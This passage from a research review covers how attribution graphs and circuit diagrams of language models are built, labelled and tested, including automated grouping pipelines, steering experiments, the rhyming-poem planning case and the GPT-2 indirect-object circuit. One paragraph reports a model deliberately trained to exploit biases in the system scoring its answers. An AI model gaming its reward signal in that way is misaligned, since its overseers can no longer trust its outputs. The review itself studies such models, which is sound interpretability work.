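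This mistake would have changed the steps in the figure, because a 6 + 9 feature does an intermediate calculation and a "sum ends in 5" feature holds a result. The model can't get directly from the separate numbers to a general feature for their sum. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers x and y directly has an input of the form p(x) + q(y) + b, where p and q are what each number contributes and b is a constant. It follows that

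input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The same argument rules out a one-step feature for sums ending in 5. With the wrong label, the figure would have shown the model doing a computation in one step when it takes at least two.

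The researchers also had trouble telling apart features that estimate a sum with different precision. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were common in the text they examined. They expect labels to be worse for subjects such as refusal, where nobody can plot every case.

The features in a box can also be much more varied than its label suggests. In the figure about Michael Jordan's sport, the box labeled "Michael Jordan" contains features that respond to "Michael", an early feature for "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included such features because they had something relevant in common on this prompt. This is defensible if readers take the label to describe the box's role in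 this one answer. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model has a unit devoted to Jordan, or that steering the same features on other prompts would affect only text about him.

A broad label can also be wrong for specific cases. If a dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its general feature for US cities may not activate on either, and the label "US cities" would then be wrong for the most obvious examples.

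### Three ways to automate the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, for the whole job. It first describes each feature, using five passages that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named boxes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges equivalent boxes and drops irrelevant ones. It also receives the prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens. They instruct it to keep features that represent Texas apart from features that make the studied model say "Texas". It never receives a feature's layer, token position or edges, so it must rely on the descriptions alone to avoid merging features that do different jobs.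 Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to new sentences. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar sentences, called probes, about them. The pipeline then records where each feature is most active. For example, one feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. In the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", typically just before the word "capital", so the pipeline named it "Say (capital)".

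Fixed rules, applied in order, turn these patterns into roles:

1. A feature that peaks on the same single word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
2. A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks much more strongly on words such as "is" and "the" is a "say" feature, named after a nearby content word.
3. A feature whose activity is spread across the sentence represents a relationship.
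4. Nearly all the others represent a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name share a box. Anyone can trace a feature's placement to a specific rule, which isn't possible when a language model does the sorting. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the cut-offs on pilot circuits and did not measure how much small changes to them would alter the boxes.

ADAG, the pipeline by Arora and colleagues, uses the information that the language-model method leaves out. It works on neurons and needs a whole set of related prompts. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes how much of the activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron adds to each candidate output. Two neurons get a similarity score a for their inputs and c for their outputs, where 1 means the same pattern and −1 the opposite one. The pipeline sets negative scores to zero and combines the two as

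2ac / (a + c),

with a result of zero if both are zero. It averages this number over the prompts on which both neurons appear. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, an ordinary average would give 0.5, but this formula gives 0.18. If c is negative, the result is zero, however similar the inputs are. The pipeline then uses spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a network of similarities into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

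This mostly solves the +4 and −3 problem. On questions about state capitals, with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every output. Standard clustering methods on the same data left between 10% and 23% of pairs opposed. The measure is lenient, because two neurons with opposite effects on all but one output don't count as opposed. The groups also weren't very distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. This score compares how close each item is to its own group with how close it is to the next nearest. Many neurons could probably have gone into a neighbouring group instead.

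### Testing whether the boxes are readable

Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that people had already annotated to test whether a language model, acting as a judge, could recognise the contents of a box from its description. In one test, the judge saw ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one that belonged to the box. It succeeded 67% of the time for human-made boxes and 83% of the time for automatic ones made from the 100 most influential features. It scored 22% on random groups, and guessing would score 10%. In the other test, the judge had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated features in the box, and it scored about 82% for both human-made and automatic boxes.

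The first test probably favours the automatic boxes, because the pipeline formed them by comparing the same kind of descriptions that the judge reads. A person might have grouped two features because they feed the same later node, and the judge doesn't have that information. The results are therefore good evidence that the automatic boxes are coherent in topic, but weaker evidence that they are better than human ones.

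Boxes can be coherent without explaining how a model does arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting boxes. About 65% described things visible in the prompt, such as particular digits or plus signs, and 29% amounted to "say a number". Only 12 boxes named anything like a step in adding. Yet the boxes in a sample of 20 of these graphs scored 87% and 70% on the two readability tests, so a reader who saw only the scores would have thought the annotation had worked.

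Arora and colleagues use a more demanding test of labels, in which one language model writes a description and another uses it to predict how strongly the box depends on each input token or affects each output. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the measured values. They compared the model's descriptions with an expert annotator's on eight boxes that people had put together for the Dallas question. For inputs, the two scored almost the same (0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert). For outputs, the model's descriptions did better (0.81 against 0.65), though that score came from the best of 20 attempts.

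These scores apply to the longer descriptions, not to the one-to-three-word labels in the figure. Another language model writes those labels, and they can vary so much that a reader could draw quite different conclusions from them. Arora and colleagues' tables give two sets of short labels for the groups from the state-capital questions. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one set and "state tokens" in the other, and group 59 is labeled as suppressing "southern capitals" in one and "major capitals" in the other.

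### Comparing the boxes with what people found

In their best-known result, Patel and colleagues compared their pipeline's output with earlier human analyses. They wrote 100 prompts asking for the capital of the state or country that contains a given place. Based on the earlier analyses, they expected a box for the state or country itself, and the pipeline produced one for 97 of the prompts. In two of the other three graphs, suitable features were present but the pipeline hadn't grouped them. The third had no such features after pruning.

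The result shows that the pipeline rarely misses a step that researchers already know to look for. How often it would find a step nobody expected is less clear. GPT-5 mini can match cities to states without the feature descriptions, and it was given both the question and the likely answer while grouping. It was told to take names only from the feature descriptions, but the model that wrote those descriptions had also been given the question. A useful control would be to run the pipeline with the prompt hidden.

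The pipeline's results also depend on the type of node. It put 60% of the nodes into boxes when they were transcoder features, but only 22% when they were neurons. For the question about the state containing Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" box.

Birardi and Paulo compared their boxes with human ones for the Dallas graph, the only graph in their study that people had labelled. Their pipeline placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight boxes, whereas the human version has 21 features in five. The automatic version had higher completeness (0.83 against 0.70) but used over 20 times as many features. Such different groupings can't match closely in which features they put together, so it is more informative to compare whether they work equally well in an experiment.

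### Testing whether the boxes have the effects their labels suggest

The experiment swaps one entity for another. To make the model answer a question about Indiana as if it were about Minnesota, Birardi and Paulo suppress the features in the boxes for Indiana and its capital and amplify those for Minnesota and its capital. They let attention respond normally to the change. The swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the first piece of the new answer.

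They used two controls. One replaces the labelled features with random features from outside the relevant boxes, keeping the same number in each layer. The other uses the features with the highest influence scores, up to the same total influence. The percentages are the share of pairs for which the swap succeeded:

| Task | Pairs | Labelled boxes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
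| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of book characters | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

When Dallas was the target, the automatic boxes succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the human boxes for 38. In both cases, the automatic pipeline supplied the features to suppress, because nobody had annotated the other states' graphs. The comparison therefore tests only the target's boxes.

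This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the automatic groupings. The controls show that changing enough features, or sufficiently influential ones, doesn't have the same effect. But the success rates are for the best of many attempts. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of boxes and, if the usual strength failed, searched for a strength that worked. The controls had similar chances, so the gap is real, but a user should expect a success rate lower than 72.8% from one attempt. Some combinations also amplify the features for the answer itself, so those swaps can succeed without showing that the model normally reaches the answer through the state.

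In three of the four tasks, the random features lowered the original answer's probability more than the labelled features did, even though they rarely led to the intended new answer. A drop in the original answer's probability in a suppression experiment is therefore weak support for a label. The swap is more convincing because the label predicts which answer should replace the original.

By that standard, Patel and colleagues' causal check is only moderate evidence. They turned off the box for the intermediate state or country, which made the correct answer less likely. Doubling the box made that answer more likely, which is more informative because damage to the model would not usually have that effect.

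Arora and colleagues steered their groups as well, and some labels did not match the results. They studied a prompt in which a rushed user asks about leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gives dangerous advice. Without steering, 28% of its answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage after they turned a group off or doubled it, with 50 answers in each case:

| Label | Turned off | Doubled |
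|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

Turning off the first group made harmful answers far more common, as its name suggests. The second group, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, had an equally large effect, which few people would have guessed from its label. The other two had the opposite effect from what their names suggest. Turning off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled them, although it also made about a quarter of the answers incoherent.

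One likely reason for the mismatch between the labels and the experiment is that the pipeline traced the groups' effects on the first token of the answer, while steering changed the neurons at every token position throughout the reply. A group can promote an opening that sounds like a refusal and still have the opposite effect on the advice that follows. Someone who strengthened "safety refusal trigger" to make the model safer would have made it more dangerous.

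For 18 + 24, ADAG produced plausible labels such as "sums near 42", and a plot over all the addition problems confirmed that this group was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140. But neither turning off nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer. The model gave 42 a probability of 93.8% with the "sums near 42" group off and 89.1% with it doubled. The label correctly describes when the group is active, but it would also lead a reader to expect a higher probability with the group doubled than with it off, and the probability was slightly lower.

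## Drawing the summary figure and choosing which case to show

The last step is to turn a pruned graph with hundreds of nodes into a summary figure with about ten boxes. No algorithm does this. For the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features, looked in their graph viewer for groups that promoted one another, and drew arrows for some of the links, such as the one from "capital" to "say a capital". They chose the groups and labels before running any interventions, so the results couldn't influence those choices. But they also had to decide which links to draw, where to put the boxes and which prompts to publish.

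### What authors leave out

On any prompt, many active features have a basic and obvious role, and Lindsey and colleagues call these parts of the graph "boring". When the model adds two numbers, for example, some features only make it more likely to output some number. These features are necessary, but they don't explain why the model outputs 95 rather than 96.

Ameisen and colleagues often omit necessary parts from their printed diagrams, so they deliberately did not measure whether the diagrams are sufficient. Someone who sees a path from 36 and 59 to 95 will probably assume that the boxes on it are enough to produce 95. No measurement supports that assumption, and the omissions suggest it is wrong.

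A summary figure can omit a large share of the influence on the model's output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", because "accountant" comes after it. Their figure for the largest model shows "accountant" features leading to "an". Yet across the dataset, only a small share of the influence on the output passed through such features, even when the model was right. The researchers think that much of the rest passed through features that recognise the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an". Omitting those features is reasonable in a figure about why the model chose "an" over "a", but the same figure would poorly explain why it produced an article at all.

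A missing arrow can mislead more than a missing box, because readers may take the gap between two boxes to mean that nothing connects them. Lindsey and colleagues focus on the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", but their graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. A joint review by Lindsey and colleagues reports similar shortcuts in Gemma-2 (2B). Suppose the path through "Texas" supplies 3 units of support for "Austin" and the shortcut supplies 1. A reader who saw only the longer path in the figure would predict that removing "Texas" cuts off all the support from "Dallas", but a quarter of it would remain.

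### Where the boxes go

Ameisen and colleagues put the prompt at the bottom of their diagrams and the answer at the top, so readers are likely to assume that a higher box belongs to a later layer. This is correct in their interactive graphs, where a node's height shows its layer. In Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, a node's height instead depends on the longest path to it from the input tokens. A layer-20 feature that gets all its input directly from a token is one step up, while a layer-5 feature at the end of a chain of four arrows is four steps up. Every arrow still points upwards, which makes the graph easier to follow, but the higher of two unconnected nodes may come from an earlier layer.

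Horizontal position often represents position in the text, but in the figures that Ameisen and colleagues use for intervention results, a box's position is unrelated to tokens unless they note otherwise. A reader who has just learned the first convention could easily misread these figures. Every feature node has a token position, so an author can avoid this by printing the token in the box whenever the claim depends on it.

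Matching layouts can also make mechanisms look more alike than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found very similar circuits. Twenty of the 27 features in the boxes they call multilingual were active on all three prompts, which is good evidence that the model shares features across languages. But only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the features that mattered most for the answer varied considerably between prompts.

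### Arrows, colours and inhibition

Readers tend to give arrows of the same width equal weight. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, the model had to suggest a follow-up question about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. Features for the patient's condition and symptoms all fed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The pregnancy features supplied by far the strongest input, followed by the blood pressure features, and arrows of equal width would hide these differences.

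Scaling the width to the attribution would fix this, but readers may then dismiss a thin arrow as unimportant. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The path from the features for these biases to the answer was quite weak, and other paths contributed more, but steering the bias features negatively changed the answer to "vegetables". Negative steering does more than remove a feature's normal contribution, so this doesn't prove that the path was decisive. Still, a reader judging by a thin arrow would not have expected the answer to change.

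Colours have no fixed meaning in this literature, so each figure needs its own legend. Lindsey and colleagues use a brown arrow when one group promotes another. In Ameisen and colleagues' addition figure, light brown and dark brown separate the path for the final digit from the path for the rough size of the sum. Their charts of feature weights use green for positive and purple for negative. In their intervention figures, they outline in orange the boxes they expected the intervention to affect.

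Inhibition needs a distinct mark, such as a line with a flat end, because most people will read an ordinary arrow as "turns up". The caption of Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" figure explicitly defines every edge as an increase in the target's activation. That is clear, but it leaves no way to show inhibition, which is common. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in late layers that are active just before a word and make the model less likely to output it. The Dallas graph includes one that makes "Austin" less likely. If the graph left it out, a reader would think that all the features for "Austin" near the output support that answer.

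Dotted lines have two meanings in Lindsey and colleagues' figures for the "small" prompts, and neither is the usual one of a weak or uncertain link. Some mark an effect that seems to work by changing where attention heads attend. The graph can't trace such changes and has no edges for this effect, so these lines are conjecture. Others mark double inhibition, in which features for English quotation marks suppress features that would otherwise suppress "large". The graph does contain the edges for this path.

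### Percentages on the boxes

After an intervention, Ameisen and colleagues label each box with the total activation of its features as a percentage of the original total. This percentage does not measure the share of the answer that the box explains or the probability of an output.

The total can also hide changes inside the box. Suppose a box has two features with activations of 8 and 2, and the intervention changes them to 2 and 6. The total falls from 10 to 8, so the figure shows 80%, even though the first feature lost three quarters of its activity. If only that feature drives the next step, the next box will drop sharply and the figure won't show why.

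The percentages also come from favourable settings. The experimenter has to choose the range of layers in which to change a cross-layer feature, and for each box, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range that lowered the answer's logit the most. This is a sensible way to find out whether a box can matter, but two boxes in the same figure may have different ranges, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

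### Choosing which prompts to publish

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The cases they highlight are the successes. If a team tries 40 prompts and publishes only the 10 it understands, readers may conclude that the method nearly always works. The researchers caution that their cases are "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and that the sample is undoubtedly biased by the limits of their tools.

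This bias also affects what readers learn about models. The method works poorly when the important computation happens in attention patterns or when error nodes dominate, so such prompts are less likely to become figures. A paper full of clear feature-to-feature paths is weak evidence that models mostly compute this way, even if each path is real. Ameisen and colleagues partly correct for this by including failures, such as the question about World War II and the scrambled malware request. Authors can do the same and also report how many prompts they tried.

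### The rhyming poem

The couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" is a good test of how much one figure can establish. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" features were already active at the line break, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. In the graph, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

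A second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", suggested that the model was also preparing for the rhyme. In this graph, the "rabbit" features fed into features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed this wording to suit "habit". Together with the steering at the line break, this result is strong evidence of planning in this couplet.

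Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The figure therefore supports the claim that the model sometimes plans words ahead, but not that it generally writes poems this way.

They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with the injected word. This shows that the model will usually write towards a word if someone else supplies it, but not how often it plans a line by picking the word itself. The scoring may also have been lenient, because one of the lines they present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

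Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a lead-in that suits it (backward planning). Being able to predict the word from the model's activations isn't enough. If a model always output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its later outputs would be easy to predict, but the task would require no planning.

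The models completed couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen traced the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model and found a different circuit from the one in Claude. In the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", the model began the second line with little planning. Near the end, "near end of line" features made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the "-ayed" sound.

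They then steered the models at the end of the first line, setting that line's rhyme features to −3 times their normal activation and adding another couplet's rhyme features at 7 times their normal activation. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the line written with steering didn't set up the new rhyme noticeably better. The larger models showed a slight trend towards backward planning, and a few of their circuits had features that seemed to prepare for short phrases such as "in the night".

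These results don't contradict those for Claude, because the models and tools differ. The Qwen graphs used per-layer transcoders, and the rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. Other studies also suggest the mechanism varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) identified a feature in Gemma2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It tends to be active at the line break after the first line, where steering can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break, and steering there doesn't work.

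*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict the rhyming word. In Gemma-3 models, probes at the line break were more accurate than probes one step later, and the largest gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, this shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Still, a figure of one couplet in one model is a poor guide to other models, even those that can rhyme.

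### How people read arrows

The best evidence on how people read arrows comes from mechanical diagrams. Heiser and Tversky (2006), in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, gave 67 students a drawing of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked them to describe the system. For 33 of them, the drawing had arrows that showed the sequence of operation. Coders then counted statements about structure, meaning the parts and their arrangement, and about function, meaning what the parts do or cause. The table gives the average per description:

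| Statements about | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Function | 1.26 | 2.24 |

In a second experiment, 196 students read a description of one of these systems and drew it. Arrows appeared in 62 of the 93 drawings based on descriptions of how the system works, but in only 16 of the 103 based on descriptions of its parts.

So arrows lead people to see a working process, and people use arrows when they want to show one. That reading was correct for the car brake, because the arrows showed how the brake works. An attribution arrow shows only how much one node contributed to another's input in the substitute model, so people who see a working process in it would read too much into it. The experiments did not test whether people believe a wrong arrow or notice a missing one.

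The format of a display can also affect how people judge causes. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), participants rated how much they agreed with causal statements about data shown in one of four formats. The average rating was 76.6 for bar charts, 71.3 for text, 68.4 for line charts and 67.3 for scatter plots. These differences are modest, and none of the formats was a network diagram.

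*Evaluating Effects of Background Stories on Graph Perception* (2021) tested 70 people on networks of grey circles joined by plain grey lines, so its results can't show how people interpret arrows or labelled boxes. *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (2020) is more relevant because its diagrams represented causes. It points out that people have to follow the path between nodes to work out the order of events. This makes a misleading vertical order more of a concern, because height is an easier but less reliable cue.

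A brief search found no experiment on how people read circuit diagrams or attribution graphs. The likely misreadings of these figures are therefore inferences from how researchers draw them and from studies of other diagrams. A simple, direct test would be to show one group the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", show another group the same path plus the shortcut, and ask both what happens when "Texas" is turned off.

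### Simplified figures and interactive graphs

Despite these risks, readers need simplified figures, because nobody can take in tens of thousands of arrows. Even Lindsey and colleagues couldn't do much with the raw graph data until they built a good viewer. With it, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, which is longer than most readers will spend on each figure.

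A simple figure can also make a claim easier to test. If "Texas" is a step on the way to "Austin", then replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features should change the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A reader would struggle to get such a clear prediction from hundreds of unlabelled nodes.

Publishing an interactive graph alongside the figure, as Lindsey and colleagues do for their case studies, lets readers check the simplification. They can see which passages activate a feature, look for edges the summary omits, and judge whether the features in a box belong together.

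Even the interactive graph is a selection. Lindsey and colleagues marked some nodes of interest so that pruning would keep them, so a node's presence doesn't prove it had enough influence to survive on its own. They also merged all the error nodes at each token, so readers can't see which layers the transcoder reconstructed badly. The viewer takes time to learn, and the researchers tell readers they can follow the paper without it. Many people will therefore see only the summary figure, and a link to the full graph won't correct any false impression it gives them.

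Readers who have no time to learn the viewer can compare a simple diagram with a moderately detailed one to see what kind of detail the simple one lacks. Lindsey and colleagues drew a moderately detailed figure for the French version of the "small" prompt. It includes a "predict size" group that they left out of the simpler diagrams because its effect was weaker than those of the other groups. It also shows the model combining the pieces of the word "contraire", which spans several tokens.

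Interactive tools also make it easier to check whether a published case is typical. People had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review. A reader who doubts that one couplet represents a model's usual behaviour can trace twenty more if the model is open and has transcoders. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not open, so outsiders can't do this for the "rabbit" couplet.

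## Testing a circuit of attention heads

The best-known circuit diagram of a language model is older than attribution graphs. Wang and colleagues drew it in 2022 to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each box is a whole head, so no transcoder introduces errors, and every test runs on the original model. Wang and colleagues also proposed three numerical tests for circuits and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of one.

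*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses the diagram's head classes as the reference answer for evaluating AI agents that try to interpret models, so it matters which parts of the diagram the experiments supported.

### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

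The circuit contains 26 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record on the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route |
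| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name if the name movers are gone |

The arrows show where each class of heads reads and writes. An S-inhibition head has one arrow from the second "John", where it reads its keys and values, and another at the final "to", where it reads its query and writes its output. The arrows don't show whether every head in a class contributes equally.

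### What the experiments showed about each class

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's signal along selected routes with its signal from a sentence containing other names. Patching the three name movers' direct routes to the output greatly reduced the gap between the two logits. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With this evidence, "name mover" is probably the best-supported label in the diagram.

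The evidence for the negative name movers is nearly as direct. Patching them raised the gap, and they scored 98% on the same copying test with the sign reversed, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

The four S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Further experiments separated two signals: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. The researchers kept or reversed the position signal p (1 or −1), and kept, randomised or reversed the name signal t (1, 0 or −1). The resulting gap was roughly

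2.31p + 0.99t.

With both signals reversed, the formula predicted a gap of −3.30 and the measured gap was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position counts more than twice as much as the name. The researchers did not work out exactly what the position signal consists of, or why these heads attend to the second "John".

The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names but the same positions produced less than 8%. This is good evidence about what these heads send, but their labels also describe how they work. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate token heads' weights detect matching tokens or copy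 positions. They also did not investigate how the model uses the induction heads' output as a pointer here rather than to continue a repeated phrase.

Three of these heads fit their class poorly, and the paper's appendix calls them "fuzzy". Head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the expected word. Head 5.9 also attends to words before the first "John". Head 0.10 doesn't show up as a duplicate detector on repeated random tokens, although it attends to earlier copies of names. The reference table in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists 0.10 with the other duplicate token heads and presents their function as settled, so an agent that described 0.10 more accurately could lose marks.

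The evidence for the previous token heads is mainly about what they attend to. Patching showed that they affect the induction heads' keys, and on random text they had the two highest scores for attending to the preceding token.

### Backup heads

Each class has several heads that do similar work, so the researchers removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The gap fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

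They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now promoted the right name. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. The label "backup name mover" fits these eight only loosely, because just four behave much like name movers in the undamaged model. Of the others, two copy both names equally, one prefers "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

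Both negative name movers also became less negative, and 10.7 began to support the right name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later explained much of this. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the negative heads attend to it less and so suppress it less. The name movers' output normally keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary", so once that output is gone, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it.

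Normalisation may account for some of the recovery, even if no other head changes its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that it contributes to this kind of compensation. Suppose the final residual stream has length 10 and another head contributes 2 units, or 0.2 after normalisation. If removing a name mover shrinks the stream to length 8, the same 2 units become 0.25.

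The 5% drop therefore measures how well the model works without the name movers, and is a poor measure of what they do in a normal run. The diagram combines both situations. Eight of its 26 heads are backup heads, whose main role appears only after the experimenter removes the name movers. A reader who took the diagram to show one normal run would overestimate what those eight heads contribute to it.

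### What the diagram leaves out

The largest omission is the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention because only attention moves information between words, and they left every MLP intact when they tested the circuit. They therefore tested 26 heads together with all twelve MLP layers, the embeddings and the normalisation.

Removing the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the gap. Each of the others looks unimportant when removed alone, but when the researchers removed them all together, the gap fell from 3.56 to −1.1 and the model preferred the wrong name. This fits Haider and colleagues' finding that the task needs every MLP block.

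The diagram also doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all. When the researchers ablated a head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name is which but keeps the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore accounts for the choice between "Mary" and "John" once the rest of the model has narrowed the options. The model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and the difference between the two names' logits doesn't cover most of the alternatives.

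### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues summarise a circuit C by the average gap it produces when they ablate every head outside it:

F(C) = average of [logit of the right name − logit of the repeated name].

If M is the whole model, circuit faithfulness is measured by

|F(M) − F(C)|,

where a smaller number is better. The 26-head circuit differs from the model by 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. This is the source of the often-quoted figure of 87%.

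A circuit can pass this test with half the mechanism missing. Suppose a model has two paths, C₁ and C₂, joined by OR, so that it produces a gap of 4 if either path works. A circuit containing only C₁ also produces a gap of 4, so it is perfectly faithful even though the model uses C₂ as well.

The completeness test catches this by removing the same parts from the circuit and the model. For every set K of the circuit's nodes,

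|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K means C without K. In the example, let K be all of C₁. The circuit then has nothing left and scores 0, but the model still has C₂ and scores 4. The difference of 4 shows that the diagram left something out.

Minimality asks whether each node v is needed. There should be some set K of other nodes for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. If the diagram contains both paths, removing one node from C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still works. The tester has to remove C₂ first and then remove the node, at which point the gap falls from 4 to 0.

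Testing completeness fully would mean trying every set of nodes, and 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes, and sets built greedily, one node at a time, to make the difference as large as possible. The differences were small for random sets and whole classes but reached 3.09 for the greedy sets, which is also 87% of the original gap. The greedy sets mix heads from different classes. For example, one contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not say what the failures meant.

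So the circuit includes the obvious substitutes, but something the diagram doesn't show can still make up for certain losses. The researchers also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the fuzzy ones. It differed from the model by only 0.1, which makes it more faithful than the full circuit. Tests on random sets of heads and on whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but on the sets found by the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

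Every head passed the minimality test, but the test is lenient. Each head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size for some choice of K. With the other name-moving heads and the negative heads already removed, removing head 9.0 lowered the gap from 0.45 to 0.41. With the other two name movers already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the gap from 1.91 to 2.11. It still passed because the formula ignores the direction of the change.

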